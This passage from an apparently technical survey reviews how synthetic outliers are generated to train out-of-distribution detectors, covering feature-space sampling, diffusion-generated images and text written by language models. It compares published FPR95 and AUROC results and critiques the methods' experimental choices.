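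Suppose five ID points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7, and k is 1. The point at 7 is the boundary point, because its nearest neighbour is four units away. If the noise produces candidates at 6.2, 7.5 and 8.4, their distances to the nearest ID point are 0.8, 0.5 and 1.4, so NPOS keeps 8.4. The point at 7 might be an unusual photograph of a known class, and the outlier would then lie close to a real ID example.

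NPOS is in principle a form of rejection sampling, which here means drawing candidates and keeping only those where the estimated ID density is below a threshold. It starts at the boundary because most draws around random ID points would land in dense regions and be discarded. These selection steps may also explain why NPOS can succeed with noise around ID features when the simpler version in the VOS experiments failed.

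NPOS also changes the classification loss to pull each ID vector towards a reference vector for its class, which makes the classes more compact. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image network on 100 ImageNet classes to test the outliers and this loss separately.

| Outliers | Ordinary cross-entropy | Loss for compact classes |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 19.2 | 15.1 |
| NPOS | 17.9 | 5.8 |

*FPR95 in percent, lower is better; values from Tao and colleagues.*

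NPOS outliers were 9.3 points better than VOS outliers with compact classes but only 1.3 points better with ordinary cross-entropy. The 1.3-point difference is uncertain because the VOS run in the first column used a different detection score. A nearest-neighbour score with no outlier training also reached 17.9%. The new sampling rule therefore seems to help much only if the features suit it.

With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, NPOS had an average FPR95 of 37.9%, compared with 41.3% for VOS outliers used with the same compact loss, and the AUROC was practically identical. NPOS was much better on iNaturalist plants (16.6% compared with 29.0%) and on textures, but about seven points worse on each of the two scene sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that a similar plant set contained almost no ID images and that a similar scene set contained mostly ID images, so the plant result may be more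 reliable.

Tao and colleagues found that moderate changes in the noise had little effect on NPOS, but that it did worse at the largest variance they tested, 10. They attribute this to outliers that overlap with ID data. The outliers may instead have been too easy to recognise, because in 512 dimensions such noise moves a vector about 72 units in a random direction, which would more probably carry it away from every class.

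Overlap can still occur with less noise. *OVOR* (2024), a paper on classifiers that learn new classes in stages, warns that NPOS can produce outliers that lie among the training examples.

### Moving between the classes

Li and Zhang (2025) argue in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that VOS can place outliers inside ID clusters and that NPOS outliers bunch together. The first problem is plausible because VOS checks a sample only against the Gaussian of its own class, so it could accept one that lies near another class. But their evidence for both claims is mostly two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances from the higher-dimensional feature space.

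Their method, HamOS, walks through the space between classes and collects outliers along the way. It maps feature vectors to points on a sphere of radius 1, in 128 dimensions for CIFAR. For each class u it finds the four closest other classes. It then starts a walk at the midpoint between the centre of u and that of each neighbour v,

b = (μ_u + μ_v) / ‖μ_u + μ_v‖.

The walk tends towards points with high OOD-ness. A point's OOD-ness is the average of its distances to its k-th nearest neighbour in class u and its k-th nearest neighbour in class v.

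Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is the negative logarithm of OOD-ness, so the valleys are far from both classes. In each round, HamOS gives the ball a random push and follows its motion for three short steps. It then accepts or rejects the new position based on how well the simulation conserved the ball's total energy. Nearly every position passes this test. HamOS runs five rounds and uses the whole sequence of positions as outliers, so some are close to the midpoint and others are farther out.

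To keep the walk out of ID clusters, HamOS also rejects a position if the highest estimated probability of a known class is more than about 1.1 times its value at the midpoint.

The published loss for these outliers appears to have a sign error. Under this loss, training minimises the average of log p_c over the classes. With two classes, this average is −0.69 for an even prediction and −2.31 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, so minimising it would make the network more confident about outliers. OE uses the same expression with a minus sign in front, which is probably what Li and Zhang intended.

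They fine-tuned existing classifiers with several methods, including CIDER, which makes the ID classes compact and spreads them apart but uses no outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, no outliers | 16.3 | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| VOS | 42.4 | 58.6 | 46.0 |
| NPOS | 14.4 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| HamOS | 10.5 | 46.7 | 44.6 |

*FPR95 in percent, lower is better; values from Li and Zhang.*

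The comparison with CIDER is the most informative, because HamOS uses CIDER's loss and adds outliers to it. HamOS improved on CIDER by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet-1K. Some of this improvement may come from the ordinary classification loss that HamOS also includes. NPOS did slightly worse than CIDER on CIFAR-100 and clearly worse on ImageNet-1K, so generated outliers did not always help.

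The results for the older methods vary widely. VOS had a standard deviation of 21 points on CIFAR-10, so its average there means little. NPOS did worse than VOS on ImageNet-1K, whereas Tao and colleagues found the opposite with CLIP. NPOS was also sensitive to the number of dimensions. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 51.4% with 128 dimensions, but 67.7% with 64 and 70.7% with 256. The FPR95 of HamOS stayed between 46.7% and 48.9% from 64 to 512 dimensions.

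Li and Zhang acknowledge that distances may become less informative as dimensions increase. HamOS also assumes that a well-trained network exists, and they tested it only on images.

### Leaving the known region

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARES* that the outliers from VOS and NPOS stay too close to the ID data. ARES (Auxiliary Range Expansion for Outlier Synthesis) tries to generate outliers much farther from that data, in four stages.

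The first stage alters ID pictures, mainly by blending them with fractals, which are intricate computer-generated patterns. The second stage computes the altered pictures' feature vectors and blends them in pairs, much as MixOE blends pixels. The third stage fits a single Gaussian to all the blended vectors, regardless of class, and keeps the least likely ones as outliers. The fourth stage trains the network to give the outliers and the altered pictures energy scores that overlap as little as possible.

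Jung and colleagues report better detection in a broad range of settings, but their second stage probably does not expand the region, because a blend of two vectors always lies on the line between them and blending in equal parts halves the variance. Any movement away from the ID data has to come from the fractals and the choice of unlikely vectors.

ARES also assumes the features are Gaussian, but more crudely than VOS, because it uses one Gaussian for all classes. That Gaussian has high density in gaps between classes near the middle of the data, so ARES will rarely choose outliers there, although the features of an unfamiliar animal that resembles two known ones might fall in such a gap.

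ARES still needs some outside data, namely a collection of fractals, but these are easy to obtain and show no objects from a known class. It must also train the network for some time before the second stage, because blending features is only useful once they distinguish the classes.

### Directions in which a class barely varies

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, take nearly the opposite view from ARES. They focus mainly on near-OOD inputs, such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal, and want outliers just outside each class. They also object that a simple Gaussian may not capture the structure of real outliers.

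Their method, GCOS, uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features of a class vary most and least. It sets aside the main directions, which together account for about 90% of the variance, and works with the rest. An outlier has the form

z = μ + αv,

where μ is the class mean, v is one of the low-variance directions (or their average) and α is the distance to move.

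To choose α, GCOS measures the Mahalanobis distances of ID examples held out of training. It finds the values of α at which z's distance would reach the 95th and 99th percentiles of those distances, and picks a random value between them. The outlier is then more unusual than 95% of ID examples but not so extreme that the network learns nothing from it.

Suppose a class has two features, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the 95th and 99th percentiles of Mahalanobis distance are about 2.45 and 3.03, so GCOS would move between 1.2 and 1.5 units from the mean along the second feature. Many ordinary members of the class are farther than that from the mean, but mainly along the first feature.

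This rule partly avoids the problem VOS has in high dimensions. In 512 dimensions, the 95th and 99th percentiles of a Gaussian sample's distance from the mean are 23.8 and 24.3 standard deviations, which is even closer to the mean than a typical VOS outlier. But GCOS places its outlier at that distance along a single direction, where an ordinary sample is usually within one or two standard deviations of the mean. A VOS outlier's distance is spread over all 512 directions, so it is only slightly unusual in each.

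Karzanov and Detyniecki report that GCOS outperforms earlier methods on near-OOD tests that use the energy score. Its training loss is zero only when the outlier's score exceeds the ID example's by a margin m, and is otherwise

S(ID example) − S(outlier) + m.

The paper defines S as the logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentiated logits, without the minus sign of the energy score. As printed, this definition would make training raise the energy of ID examples and lower that of outliers. The omission is probably a misprint, since a minus sign would make the loss match its description. The paper also reprints the VOS loss with the sign of φ reversed, which is harmless because the network learns φ.

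The percentiles come from conformal prediction, a technique that can guarantee a maximum error rate by comparing a new example with held-out ones. The guarantee requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. GCOS breaks this condition during training because the held-out examples influence the outliers, which in turn affect the network. Karzanov and Detyniecki therefore treat the percentiles as a rule of thumb and keep a second held-out set for tests that need the guarantee.

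GCOS still describes each class by a mean and a covariance. If a class forms a curve or two separate groups in feature space, the Mahalanobis distance may be a poor measure of how unusual a vector is.

### Vectors that nobody can inspect

A person checking collected outliers can see the oranges behind a flying fox and remove the picture. None of the methods above allows this kind of check on the outliers it generates. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot display VOS outliers as pictures, and instead plot them in two dimensions beside the ID features.

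Measuring a vector's distance from the ID data is not an independent check, because the generator used a similar measure to choose the vector. Li and Zhang judge their outliers mainly by how well the trained network detects OOD images. A good result indicates that the outliers were useful in training, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether a particular vector corresponds to a moose, an odd-looking dog or no possible picture.

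Auditing the outliers after training would also be difficult. These methods generate new vectors as the network changes, so there is no fixed set from which to inspect a sample of 400. People also could not judge the vectors unless an algorithm turned them into pictures, which requires the kind of image generator that VOS was designed to avoid.

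## How are outlier images generated?

People can inspect generated images, unlike feature vectors, and training on the images can adjust the whole network. The difficulty is producing an image that shows something unfamiliar but is realistic enough to be useful for training.

### Noise and GANs

Distorting ID images is the simplest way to make outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this in 2018 by adding noise, but the classifier memorised the noise pattern and did not learn to detect anything new.

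Lee, Lee and colleagues had already trained a GAN to generate outliers in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017). They wanted outliers close to the ID data, and illustrated why with a toy example of two clusters of points in a plane. A classifier trained with 100 outliers scattered over a square 100 units wide stayed overconfident near the clusters. When the 100 outliers were scattered over a square 40 units wide instead, the classifier was confident only around the clusters, and its confidence stayed low even beyond the smaller square.

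Lee and colleagues added a term for the classifier's prediction p(x) to the loss for the GAN's image generator G and its discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is a real ID example:

min_G max_D β E_G[KL(U ‖ p(x))] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))].

E_G and E_in are averages over generated and ID images, respectively. The first term measures how far the classifier's prediction is from the uniform distribution U. It equals OE's outlier loss minus a constant, and it pushes the generator towards images to which the classifier gives low-confidence predictions. The other two terms are the ordinary GAN loss, which pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator misclassifies as ID data.

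With β = 1 and ten classes, a realistic ID picture might have a class probability of 0.91 and a D of 0.5, giving the generator a loss of 1.85 − 0.69 = 1.16. Pure static might get a uniform prediction and a D of 0.01, for a loss of about −0.01. A strange but plausible picture with a divergence of 0.10 and a D of 0.3 would have a loss of −0.26. This is the lowest of the three losses, so the generator should learn to make pictures like this.

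Lee and colleagues train the discriminator, generator and classifier in turn, and the classifier learns to give uniform predictions for the generated images. Their argument that this must converge fails because it assumes that every step lowers the objective, but the discriminator's step raises it.

Lee and colleagues' method raised the share of scene photographs that a CIFAR-10 classifier detected as OOD from 14.0% to 39.1%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. For a house-number classifier, the share rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and reported the best test result for each method.

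*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) questions whether the GAN finds the boundary of the ID data. In Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional demonstration, the generated points surrounded the ID data, but the classifier had already trained on outliers placed near that data. When the GAN and classifier trained together from the start, the generated points covered only part of the boundary, even after much tuning. The loss allows this because the generator can satisfy both aims by producing many similar images from one region where the classifier is uncertain.

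*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) repeats this criticism and proposes moving each training example in directions away from the surface where the ID data lie. Since every example produces its own outliers, the outliers are more likely to surround the data.

### From a prompt to a picture

Text-to-image diffusion models later made realistic pictures much easier to produce. In training, such a model receives an image mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each step. A text encoder turns the words of a prompt into vectors called embeddings, which influence each prediction. The model can also use an embedding that corresponds to no word, so an algorithm can use it to generate a picture that would be hard to describe. Stable Diffusion, which most of the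 methods below use, was trained on 5 billion captioned images from the web.

### How Dream-OOD generates an outlier

Dream-OOD looks for unfamiliar embeddings instead of writing prompts for unfamiliar objects. It first trains an image encoder on the ID data, so that each picture's feature vector aligns with the embedding of its class name. For a picture of class y with a feature vector z of length 1, the loss is

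−log [exp(T(y)·z / t) / Σ_j exp(T(y_j)·z / t)].

T(y) is the fixed embedding of the class name, and t is a temperature of 0.1. The loss is low when the features of a hen picture are closer to the embedding of "hen" than to those of the other class names. Pictures of the same class therefore form a compact cluster in a space that Stable Diffusion can, in principle, use as input.

Dream-OOD then samples as NPOS does, adding Gaussian noise to boundary features and keeping the candidate farthest from the ID data.

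Finally, it rescales that candidate to the length of the embedding for "hen" and uses it in place of that embedding in a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a hen". Stable Diffusion turns the altered prompt into a picture, and the classifier trains on such pictures with the same loss as VOS.

Du and colleagues generated 1,000 images per class, or 100,000 in all, for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

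| Method | Training outliers | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | 48.08 | 80.15 |
| ReAct | none | 41.17 | 77.46 |
| GAN | images | 85.42 | 87.36 |
| VOS | feature vectors | 49.02 | 73.98 |
| NPOS | feature vectors | 44.00 | 46.68 |
| Dream-OOD | images | 38.76 | 40.31 |

*Average FPR95 in percent, with ID as the positive class; values from Du and colleagues.*

The GAN did far worse than training without outliers and lowered classification accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.6% to 79.5%. Dream-OOD left accuracy almost unchanged and had the best average detection on both datasets, but on ImageNet-100 it was only 2.4 points better than ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values and needs no outliers.

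The advantage also depends on the test set. On the Places scenes, Dream-OOD had an FPR95 of 39.9%, compared with 59.7% for NPOS and 45.1% for ReAct. Du and colleagues report the 19.8-point gain over NPOS, which they call the best baseline, but the gain over ReAct, the strongest competitor there, was 5.2 points. On textures, NPOS did far better than Dream-OOD, with an FPR95 of 9.0% compared with 54.0%.

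### Steering the generator

The more noise Du and colleagues added, the less the pictures based on "jellyfish" and "ladybug" resembled those animals. Moderate noise gave the best detection. The largest noise variance they tested, 0.2, produced far-OOD pictures that did little to help the network learn a tight boundary around the ID data.

The values published as variances may be standard deviations. Embeddings in this version of Stable Diffusion have 768 numbers, so noise with a variance of 0.03 would typically have a length of 4.8. The feature vector has a length of only 1, so the picture would probably have little to do with the original class. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the noise would have a length of 0.83, which better fits the gradual changes in the pictures.

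Du and colleagues also compared Dream-OOD with simpler ways to choose the input to Stable Diffusion, using the same number of images for each.

| Input to Stable Diffusion | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Class-name embedding plus Gaussian noise | 89.91 | 88.83 |
| Class-name embedding plus learned noise | 91.45 | 87.72 |
| Midpoint of two class-name embeddings | 90.82 | 87.09 |
| Names of classes outside the ID set | 87.84 | 85.87 |
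| Dream-OOD | 92.02 | 90.15 |

*Average AUROC in percent, higher is better; values from Du and colleagues.*

For ImageNet-100, the names came from the 900 other classes of ImageNet-1K. Prompting with them did worst, although it seems the most natural way to generate unfamiliar objects. Even MSP without outlier training did better, with an AUROC of 90.01%. Du and colleagues attribute Dream-OOD's advantage to outliers near the boundary of the ID data. The test images showed plants, scenes and textures, so the comparison does not establish how well object names would work for detecting unfamiliar objects.

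On CIFAR-100, by contrast, every kind of generated image raised the AUROC far above the 76.45% that MSP achieved without outliers. Even poorly chosen images helped this much, so the classifier may be learning something other than which objects are unfamiliar.

### Crossing a class boundary

A feature vector far from its neighbours is not necessarily near the point where the classifier changes its prediction. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, use that point directly. BOOD builds almost the same feature space as Dream-OOD, then moves each ID feature z in small steps that increase its classification loss:

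z ← z + α · sign(∇_z loss).

The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each coordinate, so every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by α = 0.015. BOOD counts the steps until the predicted class changes and selects the 5% of features that need the fewest. It moves these features across the boundary and then two steps further, and Stable Diffusion turns the resulting features into images.

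Liao and colleagues tested the selection and the movement separately on CIFAR-100. Moving randomly chosen features across the boundary gave an average FPR95 of 44.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full method. Generating images from the selected features without moving them gave an FPR95 of 99.6% and an AUROC of 7.8%. Those images came from ordinary ID features, so the network learned to treat images based on known classes as outliers.

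The number of extra steps also matters, because BOOD searches for the boundary between two known classes. An image just beyond the boundary of "wolf" could show either a strange animal or a fox, which is another known class. Two extra steps worked best among the values from zero to five. Liao and colleagues warn that more steps can carry a feature into another ID region. They also warn that the classifier's mistakes on unfamiliar features can cause BOOD to detect a boundary crossing incorrectly.

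BOOD had an FPR95 of 35.4% on ImageNet-100, which is 3.4 points better than Dream-OOD. The gain on CIFAR-100 was almost 30 points.

### Fitting embeddings to the generator

In *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) identify a weakness in how Dream-OOD connects two separately trained models. Its image encoder learns to map hen pictures to features near the embedding of "hen", but nothing ensures that Stable Diffusion would turn those features back into a hen. Stable Diffusion could therefore generate an outlier from a feature typical of hens, or an ordinary hen from an unusual feature.

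Their method, NCIS, lets Stable Diffusion determine the embedding. For each training image, it adds noise and adjusts the embedding e to reduce the error in the predicted noise,

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, e)‖²,

where ε is the added noise, x_t is the noisy image at step t and ε_θ is the model's prediction. The result is an embedding that makes the model more likely to generate that particular image. NCIS starts from the class-name embedding and adjusts it for only three iterations, which keeps it close to the original.

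NCIS then trains an invertible network to describe where the embeddings of each class lie. The network maps the embeddings into a new space, where some coordinates are close to zero for every member of a class. Doorenbos and colleagues call these coordinates invariants. The network cannot make the invariants small just by shrinking everything, because its design preserves volume.

Suppose the embeddings of a class have two coordinates and lie on the curve b = a². The transformation (a, b) → (b − a², a) preserves area, and its first coordinate is zero for every point on the curve. To make an outlier, one could choose 0.5 for the first coordinate and 2 for the second. Reversing the transformation gives a = 2 and b = 4.5, which is just off the curve. A single Gaussian fitted to the original points would describe the curve poorly and could assign high density to the empty space inside it.

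In the new space, NCIS fits a Gaussian to each class and samples unlikely points. A small constant added to the variances controls how far the outliers stray along the invariants. NCIS then reverses the transformation and puts the resulting embedding into a prompt. The generated images include a leopard-print boot from the "leopard" class and a green clay hamster.

NCIS had an average FPR95 of 33.9% on ImageNet-100 and 10.8% on CIFAR-100. Replacing the ResNet-34 classifier with larger networks lowered FPR95 more than switching from Dream-OOD to NCIS did. With outliers from NCIS, FPR95 on ImageNet-100 was 34.9% for ResNet-34, 25.8% for a vision transformer and 22.2% for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network.

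### The effect of resizing

Stable Diffusion normally produces images of 512 by 512 pixels, while CIFAR images are 32 by 32, so researchers have to shrink the outliers before training. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies individual pixels, which leaves jagged edges. Bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which gives a smoother image. Doorenbos and colleagues found that the choice of method had a very large effect, even though neither method changes what the image shows.

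| Resizing | Where outliers are sampled | Embeddings | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | around boundary features, as in NPOS | Dream-OOD | 48.8 |
| Bilinear | around boundary features, as in NPOS | Dream-OOD | 33.5 |
| Bilinear | along linear invariants | Dream-OOD | 29.5 |
| Bilinear | along linear invariants | NCIS | 20.2 |
| Bilinear | along non-linear invariants | NCIS | 18.6 |
| Random mix of both | along non-linear invariants | NCIS | 12.8 |

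*Average FPR95 in percent on CIFAR-100 with 6,400 outliers; values from Doorenbos and colleagues.*

The two changes in resizing account for 21.1 of the 36.0 points of improvement between the first and last rows. The new embeddings account for 9.3 points, and the two changes in sampling for 5.6. Making the changes in another order could divide the improvement differently, but resizing would probably remain important.

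Detectors seemed to perform worse when the training outliers and the test images had been resized in different ways. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely more on low-level image statistics than on image content. A network can separate generated outliers from CIFAR photographs by the traces of resizing, and will then do well on test images with the same traces. Mixing the two kinds of resizing during training makes that shortcut less reliable.

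The drop from Dream-OOD's published 40.3% to NCIS's 10.8% is therefore a poor measure of how much the outliers improved. With bilinear resizing throughout, FPR95 still fell substantially, from 33.5% to 18.6%. BOOD's large improvement on CIFAR-100 could also come partly from a difference in resizing, since its gain on the larger images of ImageNet-100 was much smaller.

Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the image and decodes it only at the end. Outlier-Aware Learning skips the decoding and uses the outliers in that compressed latent space. This gives up the main practical advantage of image outliers, which is that a person can look at them.

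### Guiding each denoising step

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, object that a small change to an embedding can have an unpredictable effect on the picture, which might still show an ordinary hen or no longer resemble a hen at all. They also argue that changing the embedding mostly changes a picture's subject and neglects differences in style. GOOD instead keeps an ordinary prompt with the class name and intervenes while Stable Diffusion removes the noise.

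At each step, GOOD estimates the finished picture from the noisy one,

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t,

where ε̂ is the predicted noise and ᾱ_t specifies how much of the original image remains at step t. It gives this estimate to an existing ID classifier and calculates how to change the pixels to make the picture look more like an outlier. It then shifts the noisy picture slightly in that direction before the next step.

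GOOD measures how unusual a picture is by its energy score and by its distance to the k-th nearest in-distribution example in the classifier's feature space. Small shifts produce pictures that still look like the named class, while large ones change the style and eventually the subject. Gao and colleagues used 25 combinations of two step sizes to get outliers of varying difficulty. They generated 23,000 images, less than a quarter as many as Dream-OOD.

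In the pictures of hens, the changes often affected the comb, feathers or claws. The outlier scores were also sensitive to these parts, so the guidance seems to damage features that the classifier uses.

| Method | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 38.8 | 40.3 |
| BOOD | 35.4 | 10.7 |
| NCIS | 33.9 | 10.8 |
| GOOD, energy score | 30.8 | – |
| GOOD, combined score | 17.7 | 19.5 |

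*Average FPR95 in percent, lower is better; values from Du and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, Doorenbos and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues.*

GOOD's main result, 17.7% on ImageNet-100, depends heavily on a new score it uses at test time. With the energy score alone, its advantage over NCIS shrinks from 16.2 points to 3.1. Using only one kind of guidance gave 32.2% or 32.9%, so combining the two added little.

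The new score is a weighted average of the energy and the nearest-neighbour distance, and its weight depends on the test data. Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence between the distances in the test set and those in a held-out ID set. The weight on the distance is

w = 1 − exp(−a × KL),

where a is a positive constant. This requires a collection of test inputs, and the result depends on how many of them are OOD.

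If a is 1 and a batch containing only outliers has a divergence of 3, the weight on the distance would be 0.95. If only 1% of the batch were outliers, the divergence and the weight would each be at most 0.03, so the score would depend almost entirely on the energy. A deployed classifier that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs might therefore perform closer to the 30.8% result than the 17.7% one.

On CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues compare GOOD with Dream-OOD but not with BOOD or NCIS, although both have much lower published FPR95 values than GOOD's 19.5%. GOOD achieved 19.5% with a diffusion model that generates 128-by-128-pixel images. With a 512-by-512 model, its FPR95 was 25.7%, possibly because shrinking the larger images loses more information.

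### Damaging the object in an ID image

Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, returns to altering ID images and uses no diffusion model. His method, ASCOOD, tries to destroy the object that defines the class while leaving the background almost unchanged. It calculates the gradient G of the correct class's logit with respect to every pixel, which measures how strongly each pixel affects that logit. It usually keeps only the largest 5–20% of the values and adds them to the image:

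x′ = x + αG.

A small addition would make the classifier more confident in the correct class. With a large α, the addition also destroys the object's appearance, so the network's confidence should drop even though the addition tends to raise the logit. Training then pushes the prediction for x′ towards uniform, as in OE. ASCOOD also standardises the feature vectors to a fixed length to limit overconfidence.

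Outliers that keep the background of an image are useful when the background can mislead the classifier. In the Waterbirds dataset, about 90% of waterbirds appear over water and about 90% of landbirds over land, so a classifier can learn to recognise the scenery instead of the bird. Regmi tested whether such a classifier would reject pictures of land or water without a bird. FPR95 was 60.4% for MSP without outlier training and 11.4% for ASCOOD, whose outliers keep the scenery but contain no recognisable bird.

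Performance depended heavily on the size of α. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, the CVPR 2026 version of this work, reports an FPR95 of 35.7% with α fixed at 10 and 17.3% with α fixed at 30. Lowering α from 300 to 30 during training gave the 11.4% result. The gradient is unreliable early in training, so a large α helps to destroy the bird, and a smaller α later produces more difficult outliers.

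Adding the gradient also helped with similar-looking classes. With some car models held out as unfamiliar, ASCOOD achieved an AUROC of 91.9% by adding the gradient, 86.3% by subtracting it and 85.4% by shuffling the most influential pixels. Subtraction lowers the logit of the correct class, so it tends to produce easier outliers.

ASCOOD does not always use the gradient to alter the image, however. The published results for CIFAR come from shuffled pixels.

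| Change to the ID image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle random pixels | 7.7 | 34.2 |
| Shuffle the most influential pixels | 7.8 | 29.9 |
| Add the gradient | 9.3 | 39.2 |
| Add Gaussian noise | 8.6 | 42.6 |

*Average FPR95 in percent for the best setting of each method, lower is better; values from* Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*.*

On CIFAR-10, simple noise worked almost as well as anything else, which seems to contradict the failure Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2018. The standardised features and a different detection score may explain part of the difference. All the test images were far-OOD, such as digits, textures and scenes, so a detector could do well without learning much about unfamiliar objects. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier is less accurate, the type of change mattered more. The published CIFAR results use the best setting in each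 column, so they may be slightly optimistic.

For ImageNet-100, Regmi reports an average FPR95 of 23.1% for ASCOOD and 36.0% for Dream-OOD, using different test sets from Du and colleagues. Almost all of ASCOOD's advantage comes from textures, where its FPR95 was 25.2% and Dream-OOD's was 60.7%. On the other two test sets, ASCOOD averaged 22.1% and Dream-OOD 23.6%. The two methods were also close on SSB-hard, which contains near-OOD objects, with AUROCs of 83.9% for ASCOOD and 83.3% for Dream-OOD.

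## How are outliers generated for text and for objects in street scenes?

Methods for generating outlier images do not transfer directly to text. Small changes to an image usually leave it recognizable as an image, but randomly changing a few words in a sentence usually produces nonsense, which a classifier can learn to reject without learning anything about unfamiliar topics. Hendrycks and colleagues found that even fluent outliers can fail if superficial cues identify them as outliers.

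Object detectors must also find an object before they can classify it. Training treats the unlabelled parts of a street photograph as background, so a detector may draw no box around a sofa on the road. An outlier for a detector therefore needs a plausible place in the scene and an accurate box.

### Text written by a language model

Collected outlier text already works well for some classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers and lowered the false alarm rate at 90% detection from 43.5% to 0.8% for a question classifier, and from 74.9% to 27.3% for a film review classifier.

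In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, to write the outliers. For near-OOD text, they gave it ID examples and asked for related but different text, such as film reviews with the same sentiment as comments from news sites. For far-OOD text, they asked for a few examples, such as ten maths questions, then showed the model some of these and asked for more. They filtered out invalid, repetitive, low-quality, and very long or short texts.

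They then trained a smaller language model, Llama-2 13B, to sort text into two known classes and a third class for outliers. One version separated toxic from non-toxic comments in the Civil Comments dataset. Another used BeaverTails, a set of prompts and answers, to separate safe answers from those involving unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating.

| Known task | Unfamiliar text | No outliers, best of four scores | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
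|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | maths problems | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Toxicity | Python problems | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Toxicity | film reviews | 61.9 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| Toxicity | statements about minorities | 83.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Unethical behaviour | maths problems | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Unethical behaviour | Python problems | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unethical behaviour | sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
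| Unethical behaviour | discrimination and hate speech | 91.7 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

*FPR95 in percent, with ID as the positive class; values from Abbas and colleagues.*

Each prompt described the kind of text in the test, which makes these results less impressive. The detector tested on film reviews had trained on generated film reviews, and the same was true for maths problems. The maths prompt also required "####" before the final answer, which is how the test dataset, GSM8K, marks its answers. The methods that don't use outliers had no such information. The table therefore mainly measures how well a language model can imitate a known kind of outlier.

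Another experiment came closer to testing unknown kinds of outlier. A detector trained on generated maths problems and generated statements about minorities had an FPR95 of zero on Python problems, which it had not trained on. But Python problems are obviously different from news comments, so this was a fairly easy test.

The test with statements about minorities is also questionable. The statements come from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless text, so they arguably belong to the two known classes. Abbas and colleagues count them as OOD because they differ from the news comments in other ways. The detector assigned 145 of the statements to a known class, and 111 of those assignments were correct.

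Training on similar outliers can also harm the original task. Accuracy on BeaverTails fell from 83.5% without outliers to 68.9% after training on generated text about sex, drugs and weapons, and to 73.5% after training on real text about these subjects. A developer can avoid this loss by keeping the original classifier and training a separate detector. For toxicity, the separate detector did slightly better on film reviews and slightly worse on ToxiGen.

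Outliers from a smaller generator, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, worked almost as well. FPR95 was 13.6% on film reviews and 18.8% on ToxiGen, and stayed at zero on maths problems.

Abbas and colleagues also tested a reward model, which scores the answers of other language models during their training. It had a win rate of 98% on a benchmark of chat answers but only 58% on reasoning. They added a layer to flag maths and code as OOD, so that developers could ignore the reward model's scores on those inputs. The layer classified 94.8% of inputs correctly with generated outliers and 95.2% with real ones.

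### Requests that fit no known intent

A banking assistant sorts requests into intents, such as reporting a lost card, and should recognise requests that fit none of them. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) train a detector for this task on two kinds of outlier that don't require anyone to write new requests.

The first kind blends the feature vectors of two examples from different known intents in random proportions. This avoids having to write a fluent sentence that lies between the two intents. But every proportion is equally likely, so one blend in ten lies at most 5% of the way from one of these real ID examples to the other, and training still labels it as an outlier.

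The second kind of outlier consists of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. These questions cover subjects far from the known intents, while the blends fall between known intents.

DROID computes features with two existing text encoders, one of which was trained further on unlabelled requests. A small network then learns the known intents and one extra class for outliers. It rejects a request if no known intent has a probability of at least 0.7. Rashwan and colleagues say they chose this threshold using only ID data, but their validation set also contained 221 unrelated questions.

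The experiments used 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents in each dataset for training and treated the rest as unknown. The results were measured with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Method | Training outliers | CLINC-150 | BANKING77 | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA-ADB | none | 89.8 | 79.3 | 85.4 |
| (K+1)-way | blends and unrelated questions | 84.7 | 71.7 | 49.7 |
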